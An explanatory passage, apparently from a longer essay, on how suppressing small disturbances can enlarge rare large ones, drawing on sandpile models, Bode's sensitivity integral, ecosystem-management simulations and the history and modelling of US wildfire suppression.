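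Load can also spill into a neighbouring network. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) joined two sandpile networks with a variable number of links. Each network had the fewest small cascades when isolated, but its largest cascades were then more likely. Adding some links cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of a network by 70 per cent, because the neighbour absorbed excess load. Beyond a certain number of links, the chance rose again, because the neighbour also sent load back and every link added capacity for more load. That extra load made larger cascades possible across the pair as a whole, even at the number of links that was best for each network individually, so an operator who measures only its own network could miss the added risk.

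### Dragon kings

In the sandpile, the same mechanism produces small and large cascades. *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017) studies systems in which the largest failures have a different mechanism. Dragon kings are extreme events that occur far more often than a power law would predict, because a mechanism absent from small events drives them.

In their model, each node is weak or strong, and a random node comes under stress at each step. A strong node under stress becomes weak, and a weak one fails. The failure then spreads to any weak node with at least one failed neighbour and any strong node with at least two. Afterwards, all failed nodes return to service, and each weak node that failed has a small chance of becoming strong. This represents the common practice of reinforcing equipment where it has broken.

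Most failures stay inside one cluster of weak nodes because the strong nodes around it hold. But if the first cluster is large enough, it is likely to touch some strong node twice and bring it down. The failure then spreads to other clusters, which bring down more strong nodes, until over 99.9 per cent of the network has failed. When Lin and colleagues made strong nodes unbreakable, these dragon kings disappeared and only the power law remained. The starting cluster size at which a dragon king becomes likely grows roughly as the 0.59 power of the network's size, so a network ten times as large needs a starting cluster only about four times as large.

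They then compared ways of allocating the same amount of reinforcement. One method samples several weak nodes, finds the cluster each belongs to and reinforces a node in the largest cluster. With enough samples, this reduced dragon kings by orders of magnitude. With a single random sample, dragon kings were more frequent than under the original rule. This is probably because the original rule already favours large clusters, which supply more failed nodes to reinforce, and random sampling loses much of that advantage.

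In this model, unlike in the sandpile, small failures show where the network is weak and prompt repairs. Lin and colleagues did not test a controller that prevents small failures, but under their rules it would stop the failures that prompt reinforcement while strong nodes went on degrading. A network with a separate inspection programme would not depend on failures to reveal its weak points.

### Highly optimised tolerance

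Rare, large failures can also result from good design. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle describe "robust, yet fragile" systems, which withstand the disturbances their design anticipates but can fail badly under rare ones or because of a small design flaw. Carlson and Doyle call the mechanism highly optimised tolerance.

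One example is a forest with a limited supply of firebreaks. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and a fire burns the whole patch between the breaks around it. Let p be the frequency of sparks at some place and l the area of the patch there. The expected loss per unit of forest is proportional to pl. The firebreaks around a patch have a length proportional to √l, so their cost per unit of forest is proportional to 1/√l. The sum of the expected loss and the firebreak cost is lowest when l is proportional to p^(−2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are therefore 100 times larger. Each fire there burns 100 times as much forest, but the expected loss per unit of forest is only a tenth as large.

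This forest and the sandpile can both produce many small events and a few enormous ones, but they need different remedies. No fuel builds up in the firebreak model, so letting small fires burn would not make later ones smaller. The model is vulnerable because of where the firebreaks are. If the sparks move to a region that used to be safe, they land in large unbroken patches. A designer who gives extra weight to large fires can shorten the tail, but Manning and colleagues note that this leads to more small fires and a larger average.

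Manning and colleagues, partly crediting Newman and others, describe a flaw in the original version of the model, which uses a square lattice of trees and empty cells. A firebreak in this version is a line of empty cells one cell wide, and the only loss it causes is the missing trees. On a lattice of a million by a million cells, firebreaks every thousand cells would take up about 0.2 per cent of the forest and limit every fire to a millionth of it. As the lattice grows, both figures can shrink towards zero, wherever the sparks fall. Taken literally, the model implies that managers could eliminate practically all fires by giving up almost none of the forest. Later versions fix this by putting an explicit penalty or limit on firebreaks. The general point about trade-offs still holds, but the lattice version can't show what fire protection costs.

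### Can load leave without a failure?

The sandpile argument holds only if load accumulates and leaves mainly through failures. If 90 per cent of the sand left by another route, cascades would have to remove only 0.1 grains per round. By the balance equation, their average size at μ = 0.05 would then fall from 133 to about 13.

*Sand and fire* (Gang, Jia and Herniter, 2021) models prescribed burning with grains of sand on a grid. The researchers dropped 64,000 grains on a 20 by 20 grid and at regular intervals emptied every site that held three grains, the most a site could hold. Burning every 800 grains, or less often, had no visible effect on the distribution of avalanche sizes, but more frequent burning made large avalanches steadily rarer. This threshold makes sense because 800 grains add an average of two per site, enough to replace much of what a burn removes. The simulation assumes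 that burns remove fuel and never escape, so frequent enough burning was bound to help. The researchers also looked for the effect in state fire records, but the trend in Florida was compatible with chance (p = 0.298), and California and Georgia showed almost no trend.

*Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that may remove one grain before each new one lands, with a penalty of β topplings per removal. The controller minimises the long-run average of avalanche size plus penalties. The paper proves that never intervening is best exactly when β is at least as large as the greatest average number of topplings that removing a grain from any node would save. On a line of 99 nodes where sand leaves only at the two ends, the greatest saving is 1,250 topplings, at the middle node. For smaller β, the best policy removes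 sand from a stretch around the middle, and the stretch widens as β falls. When β is below one, the controller should remove a grain whenever there is one.

So a controller can keep both small and large failures rare if draining the load carries little penalty. It then acts in almost every round, which a controller penalised for each action would avoid. The proof also assumes that damage is proportional to avalanche size, and removal would be more valuable if large avalanches did disproportionate harm. An earlier analysis, *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout, 2026), considers only the next avalanche after a removal from a square block of full sites. The best sites for removal balance shrinking the largest avalanches against shrinking a greater number of them.

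### Do the prevented failures release enough?

The argument's second requirement is that the failures the controller prevents would have released a substantial share of the load. Earthquakes roughly meet the first requirement, since strain builds up along a fault and earthquakes release much of it, but small earthquakes do not meet the second. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes one magnitude lower are about 10 times as frequent, but each releases about 32 times less energy, so together they release only about a third as much. If a fault produces earthquakes up to magnitude 8, those of magnitude 5 or below account for only about 3 per cent of the total energy released.

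Preventing those small earthquakes would add very little to the strain that causes the large ones, and triggering small earthquakes on purpose would not remove that strain. It would take about 32,000 magnitude 5 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 8, but by the same rule of thumb only about 1,000 occur for each magnitude 8.

By this test, small cascades are no more useful in a critical sandpile, where those below a thousandth of the maximum size also carry only about 3 per cent of all topplings. Noël and colleagues' controller still has a large effect because it stops cascades from starting, before anyone can tell how far each would spread. It therefore also prevents the medium and large cascades that would have released most of the sand.

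A crew that puts out every ignition early also puts out some fires that would have burned for weeks. The load left behind by suppression therefore depends on everything the stopped disturbances would have released, including the few that would have grown large. In a forest, this is the area the extinguished fires would have burned, which nobody can observe directly.

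## Why can smoothing short-term variation increase it over longer periods?

The sandpile controller could change when topplings happened, but not their long-run total. Feedback control has a similar limit. A controller that reacts to past deviations can reduce fluctuations at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. This happens even when no fuel or load builds up, so it is a separate way steady control could make large disturbances worse.

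### Fast and slow variation

Statisticians can break a fluctuating record, such as the phosphorus that enters a lake each year, into waves with different periods. A wave's frequency is one divided by its period, and the record's spectrum gives the variance at each frequency. The shortest wave that yearly data can show has a period of two years, up in one year and down in the next. A record is white if every frequency has the same variance, and red if slow waves account for most of the variance.

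Engineers describe a controller by dividing the size of each wave with the controller by its size without it. This ratio is |S|, the magnitude of the sensitivity function S. The controller shrinks disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1.

Suppose the operator of a sewage plant wants the phosphorus load on a lake to change little from one year to the next. After a high year the operator treats the sewage a little less thoroughly, so that the load comes down gradually, and after a low year a little more thoroughly. Let d_t be the deviation from the average load that year t would have brought without the operator, and y_t the deviation that reaches the lake. One such rule is

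y_t = d_t + 0.5 y_(t−1)

Under this rule, |S| is 2/3 for the fastest waves and 2 for the slowest, so waves with periods shorter than about 4.8 years shrink and longer ones grow. If d_t is white noise, the typical change from one year to the next falls by 18 per cent, while the typical deviation of a ten-year average rises by 86 per cent.

An owner who looks only at year-to-year changes would be pleased with this operator. Suppose the deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner counts an escalation whenever the load jumps by more than 3 from one year to the next. Escalations occur in 3.4 per cent of years without the operator and 0.9 per cent with it.

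### Bode's integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode found the general limit for continuous signals. Okano, Hara and Ishii (2007), in *Characterization of a Complementary Sensitivity Property in Feedback Control*, give the version for signals measured in steps:

(1/2π) ∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Because the integral is zero, ln|S| averages zero over all frequencies ω from −π to π. If the controller shrinks disturbances at some frequencies, making ln|S| negative there, it must amplify them at others, where ln|S| is positive. The formula holds for a linear system with one input and one output whose rules do not change over time. The system must be stable both with and without the controller, and the loop must contain a delay of at least one step.

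The delay matters because each year brings some deviation that can't be predicted from earlier years. A controller that acts on past measurements can shift the next deviation by a known amount, but it can't shrink the unpredictable part. The sewage plant could shrink it with a holding tank that kept back half of each deviation before it reached the lake and released that half gradually over later years. The rule would then be y_t = 0.5 d_t + 0.5 y_(t−1). The fastest waves would shrink to a third of their size and the slowest would stay the same, so none would be amplified. Smoothing therefore doesn't have to amplify slow variation when the controller can catch a disturbance before it arrives.

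For a controller with a delay, simple arithmetic gives the price of smoothing. If it halves disturbances over 30 per cent of the frequency band, ln|S| is −0.69 there, and the average amplification over the other 70 per cent has to be 2^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.35. (The average is a geometric mean, so the peak may be higher.) The price rises steeply as the controller widens the band:

| Share of the band where disturbances are halved | Average amplification elsewhere, stable system | Total variance relative to no control, stable system | Average amplification elsewhere, unstable system |
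|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 16 | 51 | 43 |

The third column assumes white disturbances and an even amplification over the rest of the band, which is the best case. Total variance rises in every row because a delayed controller can't reduce it when the next disturbance is unpredictable. Total variance can fall if the disturbances are concentrated at a few frequencies. For example, it falls by 59 per cent when 90 per cent of the variance is in the 30 per cent of the band where the controller halves disturbances.

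The last column shows the extra amplification when a system is unstable without control. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, prove that the average of ln|S| for such a system equals the sum of ln|p|, where each p is the factor by which one kind of deviation grows per step if nobody intervenes. In their example of a magnet that holds an object in the air, p is 1.2214. Disturbances therefore grow by 22 per cent on average over the whole band, and any reduction at one frequency adds to the amplification at the others. They prove a similar result for systems with several variables, using the determinant of S in place of S. In these systems, a controller can also move variation from one variable to another.

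*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares the conserved quantity to dirt and the designer to a ditch digger, who leaves a mound somewhere for every hole. Stein uses the balancing of a broomstick to show the effect of instability. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and a person can respond well only to movements slower than about two cycles per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly over that range, Stein's formula gives a value of about 2.2 for a one-metre stick with its mass at the tip, and about 12 for a 10-centimetre one. With the shorter stick, even a small error in the person's movements is enough to make it fall.

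The formula gives fast and slow variation equal weight. Engineers usually reduce slow errors and accept more fast ones. *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy* (Brock and Durlauf, 2004) describes the same trade-off in economic policy, where a rule that removes slow swings makes fast ones worse. The sewage operator made the opposite choice, reducing fast variation but increasing slow variation. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the lake responds to slow disturbances.

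### Why slow pushes are more dangerous near a threshold

Suppose the lake keeps 80 per cent of its displacement from one year to the next, so that its state x follows

x_(t+1) = 0.8 x_t + y_t

If the load pushes the lake by +1 one year and −1 the next, each push undoes most of the last, and x settles into swings of about 0.56 either side of zero. If the load pushes by +1 every year, the pushes add up before the lake can recover from them, so x passes 4 after eight years and approaches 5.

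Let the edge of the clear-water basin be at 4. With white deviations and no operator, the lake would be beyond that point in about 0.8 per cent of years. With the operator's smoothing the figure is 8.7 per cent. Part of the increase comes from the larger total variance, but if someone scaled the smoothed pushes back to their original size, the figure would still be 5.8 per cent, because several high years now tend to come in a row. The holding tank would lower it to 0.3 per cent. (These figures treat the lake as linear up to the edge. In a real basin the pull back weakens near the rim, which makes crossing easier.)

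The operator has cut escalations by nearly three quarters but made the regime shift about ten times as likely. The owner counts the escalations but not the regime shift.

The effect depends on how slowly the lake returns. For pushes of the same size, a correlation of 0.5 between one year's push and the next raises the typical displacement by 53 per cent in a lake that keeps 80 per cent of its displacement each year, but by only 11 per cent in one that keeps 20 per cent. The return usually slows down near a threshold, so slow variation does the most harm to a system already close to one. *Climate reddening increases the chance of critical transitions*, by van der Bolt, van Nes and colleagues (2019), similarly concludes that systems that depend on the climate are more likely to tip when its variations last longer.

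### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) is the main study of this effect in managed ecosystems. A safe operating space is the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to cross any known critical threshold. Managers who use the idea normally let the system vary freely inside that range. Carpenter and colleagues tested whether reducing this variation moves the boundaries of the range. They simulated three ecosystems, each with a desirable and a degraded state, and compared managers who smoothed variation over a few years with managers who did not.

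The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the lake stays clear at phosphorus loads below 1.47 grams per square metre a year. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 the water stays turbid and full of algae. The manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to the load to offset the effects of recent shocks. These changes reduced the variation in water quality at periods shorter than about six years and increased it at longer ones. The simulated lake left its clear state at a lower load with smoothing than without it.

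In the second model, a fish population has a high stable level and a low one, with an unstable level between them. As the harvest rate rises, the high level and the unstable one move closer together until they merge and the population collapses. Carpenter and colleagues gave this fishery two kinds of manager:

- One manager acts directly on the environmental shocks. Reducing their short-term variance made the population collapse at a lower harvest rate. Making the shocks whiter, which meant accepting larger changes from year to year, had the opposite effect.
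- The other manager watches the catch and adjusts it to keep it steady. The population again collapsed at a lower harvest rate, but this manager also took slightly more fish on average. The result therefore mixes the effect of slower variation with that of heavier fishing.

The second manager is more realistic, since few people can control the shocks that reach a wild fish population. Carpenter and colleagues concede that this is true of many ecosystems. The clearest evidence in their fishery model therefore comes from a kind of control that managers rarely have.

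The third model is a dry rangeland where cattle eat the grass and woody plants compete with it. The manager tries to keep the amount of grass steady by using fire, cutting or herbicides on the woody plants. Without smoothing, grass declined gradually and levelled off as the number of cattle increased. When the manager reduced the grass's short-term variation, the grass collapsed at a lower number of cattle and woody plants took over completely. When the manager instead reduced the slow variation and let the grass fluctuate more from year to year, grass stayed plentiful at every number of cattle tested.

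This last result and the whiter shocks in the fishery show that control itself did not cause the collapses. With the same tools, a manager could protect the grass or destroy it, depending on which frequencies of variation they reduced. But the protective choice makes the yearly supply less predictable, and Carpenter and colleagues expect that managers and the public may reject it for that reason. A controller judged over a two-year term would have the same incentive to reject it.

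### Has the safe operating space shrunk?

Carpenter and colleagues describe their result as a change in the boundaries of the safe operating space, and the load or harvest that a fluctuating system can bear does change. In the lake and the first fishery, however, the manager changes only the shocks. The equations for the lake's response to a given load stay the same, as do their thresholds at 1.47 and 1.84. Ecological resilience, the size of push that the system can take, is therefore unchanged for a given average load, but long runs of pushes in one direction become more common.

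The distinction makes little difference to a manager setting a phosphorus limit, because the safe load is lower either way, but it does affect the remedy. If smoothing has only made the pushes slower, the old pattern of shocks returns as soon as the manager stops smoothing. But if it has also changed a slow variable, such as the share of drought-resistant grass in a pasture, the damage may last long afterwards.

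The space can also shrink for reasons other than smoothing. Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues, in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems*, point out that climate change can lower the safe limit on pollution or harvest. They cite an estimate that nutrients in lakes would have to fall by a third to offset the effect of one degree of warming on the risk that cyanobacteria take over. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (2025) finds, in a theoretical model of harvesting, that the space is smaller when an ecosystem's productivity depends on its biodiversity. At low harvests, every starting point led to a sustainable outcome only when the model left out this dependence. A limit calculated in the past may therefore leave less room for slow swings than it seems to.

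### How far the result carries

Bode's formula does not apply exactly to any of the three ecosystems, because none is linear. Carpenter and colleagues say that for such systems there is "no theory as complete and clear as Bode's law". Control theorists have extended part of the law. In *Sensitivity analysis of networked control systems via an information theoretic approach*, Okano, Ishii and Hara use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, to derive similar limits for feedback loops with nonlinear elements. Such limits constrain how much a signal fluctuates, but they don't predict whether the fluctuations will carry a lake over a threshold, which depends on the shape of its basin of attraction.

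The formula also fits some controllers better than others. The sewage operator and most of the simulated managers act every year, so they are not minimising the number of actions. A threshold rule leaves both fast and slow waves unchanged until it acts. The danger comes from an objective that rewards short-term steadiness, or from counting only sudden changes as escalations.

Carpenter and colleagues list other ways smoothing might do harm, including making the system less hardy to shocks and leaving fewer chances to learn how it behaves. Smoothing also interferes with the usual warning signs of a coming shift. Morr and Boers (2024) explain in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise* that these signs are reliable only when the disturbances are white noise with constant statistics. The three simulations do not test these other harms. For some of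 them, Carpenter and colleagues rely on earlier case studies, such as the irrigated farms of the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia. Farmers there specialised in valuable crops and coped well with changes in markets and weather, but standardised production made the groundwater saltier and brought the region close to a threshold. The system looked well managed while it became more fragile. However, the growing danger was salt, a slow variable, so the case doesn't show that smoothing moved variation from fast frequencies to slow ones.

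A direct field test would take a long time. It might compare 30-year records from two similar lakes, one with a smoothed phosphorus load and one without. Each record would contain only three separate frequencies with periods of ten years or more. For a difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level, the slow variance in one record would have to be more than about 4.3 times that in the other, but the operator's rule in the example above raises it only about threefold. Ten independent pairs of lakes would be more than enough to detect a threefold difference, though neighbouring lakes share their weather and are not fully independent. The test would show only that slow variation had increased. To find out whether this makes more lakes turn turbid, researchers would need lakes that are already near their limit, and some of those might not recover.

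According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015), people may need to accept more variability in natural resources, but the study's findings are not an argument against managing them. Carpenter recommends trying alternatives that seem "sensible and safe" and learning from the results. For the sewage operator, that could mean letting the load vary from year to year while keeping its ten-year average well below the limit.

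## What has fire suppression done to forests?

US national forests are the closest thing to a long trial of early suppression. In two days of 1910, wind-driven fires burned about 1.2 million hectares of Idaho and Montana. The country responded with a policy of aggressive suppression, as *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine and Mixed-Conifer Forests* (2014) recounts. According to *Federal Forest Fire Policy in the United States* (2005), Henry Graves, the second chief of the US Forest Service, was at first somewhat open to the cautious use of fire. But in 1935 the agency adopted the 10 a.m. policy, which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. The deadline applied in all weather and all forests, including remote ones where a fire threatened nobody.

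The policy seemed to work for a few decades, and by the 1960s far less of the national forests burned each year. Meanwhile, ecologists had found that some forests depend on fire. The National Park Service began to let some lightning fires burn in the late 1960s, and the Forest Service dropped the 10 a.m. policy in 1978, but both agencies still put out most fires. A run of large fires began in 1987, and firefighting grew from less than 10 per cent of the Forest Service's budget in 1992 to more than 40 per cent in 2007.

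Calkin and colleagues (2005) examined Forest Service records in *Forest Service Large Fire Area Burned and Suppression Expenditure Trends, 1970–2002*. Each year, between 97.2 and 99.7 per cent of fires stayed below 300 acres (121 hectares). Larger fires were on average 1.1 per cent of all fires, but they burned 97.5 per cent of the total area. In rounder numbers, *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of research for general readers, reports that the Forest Service stops nearly 99 per cent of fires before they reach 300 acres, and that the other 1 per cent account for 98 per cent of the burned area.

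The 10 a.m. policy ordered crews to suppress fires early. Its history, like that of the spraying in New Brunswick, is therefore evidence about the effects of early suppression, but not about what leads a controller to suppress early.

### Fuel accumulation and suppression bias

In a dry ponderosa pine forest, the slow variable is fuel. For centuries, fires crept through the grass and needles every few years, consuming fallen wood and killing saplings. Most large pines survived because they have thick bark and few low branches. Without these fires, dead wood piles up and young trees fill the gaps. Flames can then climb the young trees into the crowns of the old ones, so a fire that would once have passed underneath can kill the whole stand. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox, because putting out fires now makes later ones harder to control.

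Fire crews aren't the only cause of the fuel buildup. In the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, the old pattern of fires ended in 1899, before the 1910 disaster that prompted national suppression. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, explain that the railway reached New Mexico in 1879 and brought millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that had carried the fires. Settlers also displaced the Indigenous peoples who had burned the land on purpose, and loggers later took many of the large, fire-resistant trees. Crews then kept fire out for most of the twentieth century. Ecologists call all of this fire exclusion, and nobody has cleanly separated how much of the fuel buildup is due to the crews.

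Suppression can also make the average fire more severe without changing the forest. Suppose 90 fires start in mild weather and would each burn 100 hectares, a tenth of them severely. Another 10 start in extreme weather and would each burn 1,000 hectares, half of them severely. Crews can stop 81 of the mild fires but only one of the extreme ones.

| | Nobody intervenes | Crews suppress |
|---|---|---|
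| Total area burned (hectares) | 19,000 | 9,900 |
| Area burned severely (hectares) | 5,900 | 4,590 |
| Share of burned area that is severe | 31% | 46% |

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*, call this suppression bias. They compare it to the overuse of antibiotics, which kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

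Fuel accumulation and suppression bias need different remedies. If crews stopped suppressing fires, the mild fires would return the next season and the bias would vanish, but the fuel would stay until something burned or removed it. Before a fire arrives, only fuel accumulation lowers a forest's capacity to recover. Suppression bias does its harm through the fires themselves, because a forest that burns severely loses the trees that would have reseeded it. In the example above, the crews still prevented 1,310 hectares of severe burning. Suppression can increase the total severely burned area only if the mild fires it prevents would have limited severe fire, for example by consuming fuel.

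### Kreider's simulation

Kreider and colleagues built a simulation because almost no landscape is free of suppression, and agencies keep few records of the effort that goes into small fires. Each fire starts on a random day of a 150-day season. It can smoulder for up to three days and goes out if the fuel stays too damp to burn. Otherwise it spreads as an ellipse, at a speed that depends on the wind and on the amount and moisture of the fuel. The model estimates tree deaths from the length of the flames and converts them to a severity score from 0 (unburned) to 3, where anything above 2.25 counts as high severity.

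The same fire, with the same weather, then burns under five policies:

- **No suppression:** nobody intervenes.
- **Moderate, High and Maximum:** crews arrive after four hours, two hours or one hour. They usually stop a fire that is still small and weak. If it escapes, they go on fighting it, but they achieve almost nothing once it burns intensely. Kreider and colleagues call these policies regressive, by analogy with a tax that falls most heavily on small incomes.
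- **Progressive:** crews make no early attack. They let low-intensity fire spread and hold back more of it as its intensity rises, up to the point where no crew could work.

Kreider and colleagues simulated 5 million fires across a range of dryness and another 5 million across a range of fuel. For each range, they ran 1,000 ignitions at 25 levels and repeated everything 40 times. The dryness levels span 240 years of drying at the rate climate models project for high emissions. The fuel levels span 240 years of buildup at the rate excess fuel appears to have accumulated in the western United States.

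| Policy | Change in average severity | Equivalent amount of climate change | Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | Time for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | – | – | 39 years | 94 years |
| Maximum | +0.21 | 102 years ahead | 14 years | 19 years |
| Progressive | −0.04 | 17 years back | 44 years | 133 years |

Maximum suppression more than doubled the proportion of the average fire's area that burned at high severity, compared with no intervention. Across the range of fuel levels, it raised average severity by 0.22, as much as 102 years of fuel accumulation would. Over a human lifetime, suppression bias raised severity more than either the drying climate or the growing fuel load did alone. Progressive suppression lowered the proportion of high-severity burning by about 16 per cent.

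The increase of 0.21 is 7 per cent of the full severity scale, so the comparison with a century of climate change makes it sound more dramatic than it is. In this model, a century of drying raises the average severity of unsuppressed fires by only the same amount. Under a lower-emissions scenario, 0.21 would equal more than a century of drying, although suppression would be no more harmful.

University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* reported that burned area grows three to five times faster with suppression. Doubling times measure growth relative to the starting area, though, and that area is much smaller with suppression. If the rates for a drying climate compound over all 240 years, burned area grows about 70-fold without suppression and more than 100,000-fold under Maximum suppression. Crews in this model can only make a fire smaller, so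 the suppressed area can never exceed the unsuppressed one and must have started at less than a thousandth of its size. Maximum suppression prevents almost all fire in a damp climate but becomes less effective as the climate dries. People who live under it see less fire at every stage than people without suppression, but they see it increase much faster and have had less reason to prepare.

Under Maximum suppression, the largest 1 per cent of simulated fires burned 91 per cent of the total area, close to the 98 per cent in the Forest Service's records. With no suppression, the largest 1 per cent burned 4 per cent, which is probably too low for any real forest. The simulated fuel is continuous, with no rivers, rock or recent burns, so an unsuppressed fire burns until the weather stops it, and many grow large. In a real landscape, some would run out of fuel early, so fire sizes would be uneven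 even without suppression. The match with the records therefore doesn't show how much of the unevenness in real fire sizes suppression caused.

Suppression can reduce the share of burned area that comes from large fires. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated Mediterranean landscapes and found that strong active suppression cut the total burned area by up to about 89 per cent. Large fires accounted for 82 to 85 per cent of the burned area without suppression, and a smaller share with it. The result depends on whether crews can contain a large fire. Kreider and colleagues assume that crews mostly cannot in extreme weather, which fits American experience.

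Kreider's model also simulates each fire independently of the others, so suppression never adds to the fuel. This omission is deliberate because it isolates the bias, but it probably understates the overall effect of suppression. It also prevents the simulation from showing a loss of recovery capacity, so evidence of that has to come from real forests.

### Recovery after severe fires

Most conifers in the dry forests of the western United States come back from seed, and their seeds seldom travel more than about 100 metres from a living tree. The size of a treeless patch therefore matters a great deal. In a circular patch of 10 hectares, about four fifths of the ground lies within 100 metres of the edge. In a patch of 1,000 hectares, only about 11 per cent does. (Real patches have ragged edges and the odd surviving tree, so they do somewhat better.)

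Davis, Robles and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced fire severity offers near-term buffer to climate-driven declines in conifer resilience*, combined records from 10,230 plots in 334 fires between 1984 and 2018. They modelled the probability of at least one conifer seedling in a 100-square-metre plot ten years after a fire. In their low-severity scenario, the nearest seed tree is 10 metres away and trees still cover 30 per cent of the surroundings, compared with 150 metres and 10 per cent in the high-severity scenario. Going from low to high severity lowered the median probability by 0.34 on average, while climate change from one 20-year period to the next lowered it by 0.12.

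Seedlings were likely after a mild fire but unlikely after a severe one on 26 to 42 per cent of the forest studied, depending on the period and the climate scenario. This is the best evidence that severity affects recovery across a whole region. The two averages don't quite show that severity matters more than climate, though, because one compares two very different fires and the other compares two neighbouring periods. A larger change in climate would have produced a larger effect.

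Researchers have sampled more than 1,200 fire-scarred trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains. A scar forms when a fire wounds a tree without killing it, and the growth rings give the year. From 1508 to 1899, a fire large enough to scar trees at a tenth or more of the sites came every three years on average, and the longest gap was 12 years. The next significant fire after 1899 came in 1977. Wion and colleagues estimate that the old pattern would have produced 20 large fire years in between.

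Since 1995, fires have burned about 103,000 of the 240,000 hectares in the study area, and 61,000 hectares have lost nearly all their trees. Within the perimeter of the 2011 Las Conchas fire, the loss is 71 per cent. Oak and other shrubs resprout from their roots after a fire, shade out conifer seedlings and burn again readily. About a third of the burned area has burned at least twice. Before 1995, the largest shrub patch on record in these mountains covered 368 hectares.

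In resilience terms, much of this land seems to have crossed from a forest basin into a shrubland basin. It is too early to be certain, because the oldest of these burns is only about 30 years old, and a slow-growing forest in its first decades of recovery can look much the same as one that has gone for good. Wion and colleagues also cite Young and colleagues (2025), who found that some conifer seeds survive in the crowns of trees killed by extreme fire. These seeds could let trees return in places that the usual 100-metre rule would exclude.

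Wion and colleagues tested whether such severe burning could have happened before by placing patches like the modern ones on the map at random, many times. Every arrangement destroyed at least one fire-scar site, and the average one destroyed 38 per cent of those with a record at the time. They conclude that nothing comparable had happened in 500 years. Their test has a weakness, because a severe fire in 1600 would have destroyed the scarred trees in its path, and nobody would have sampled them. The test could therefore miss one bad episode in the gaps between sites, but not a long series of them. If random fires had removed a quarter of the forest every 30 years, only about 2 per cent of it would have escaped for 400 years, leaving little to sample.

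If severe fires continue at the recent rate and no forest regrows, a quarter of the 1995 forest will remain in 2115. Less could remain if the climate gets hotter, or more if severe fires decline because there is less unburned forest.

Many forests elsewhere also still burn less often than they once did. Parks and colleagues documented this in 2025 in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases in area burned*. A fire deficit, meaning less fire than the historical amount, can coexist with record severity. The Jemez Mountains have had both too few fires and too much severe fire within one lifetime.

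*Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* (2020) found that about 74 per cent of communities in Canada's boreal forest have little recently burned forest around them, with 10 per cent or less of it under 30 years old. Young forest often slows a fire, so decades of protection may have left these towns more exposed. Across the western boreal region as a whole, however, *Mitigating increasing wildfire risk through fuel break innovations* (2025) reports that fires over the past 25 years have been more frequent and extensive than they were historically. One would expect less fire near towns and more further away if crews concentrate on protecting people while the climate dries the rest of the forest.

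### Where fires returned

If suppression has weakened forests, allowing fires to burn again should help. The best-known attempt is in the Illilouette Creek Basin, about 20,000 hectares of high-elevation forest in Yosemite National Park. *Pyrodiversity promotes interaction complementarity and population resistance* describes how managers suppressed fire there from the late 1800s until the early 1970s, then let lightning fires burn. After about 30 years, the basin had almost regained its earlier pattern of fires, with a patchwork of burns of different ages and severities.

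Over 40 years, forest cover in the basin fell by 22 per cent, shrubland grew by 24 per cent and the area of meadow tripled. Some areas became much wetter, and hydrological modelling suggests that streams carry a few per cent more water than they would if fires were suppressed.

Illilouette lost 22 per cent of its forest, close to the 25 per cent lost in the Jemez Mountains, but the two losses started from different conditions. The first map of Illilouette dates from 1969 and 1970, after trees had spread and thickened for almost a century without fire, so some of the forest that the fires removed had grown because of suppression. The fires also left a patchwork, in which a burned area is more likely to have living trees or damp meadow nearby. Forest cover alone is therefore a poor measure of recovery capacity.

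Illilouette is one basin, and nobody has logged or grazed it commercially, so it may have been unusually easy to restore. Sugarloaf Creek Basin, in the neighbouring Sequoia and Kings Canyon parks, has had a similar policy, but its main vegetation and soil moisture changed relatively little in 47 years. It is less productive than Illilouette and burns less often, and its fires kept to the drier sites. Letting fires burn also reduces the carbon stored in living trees. In two Sierra Nevada basins where managers have done so, this carbon fell by an average of 22 to 48 per cent, while it stayed roughly constant in a nearby basin that has hardly burned. That basin could still lose the carbon in a future fire.

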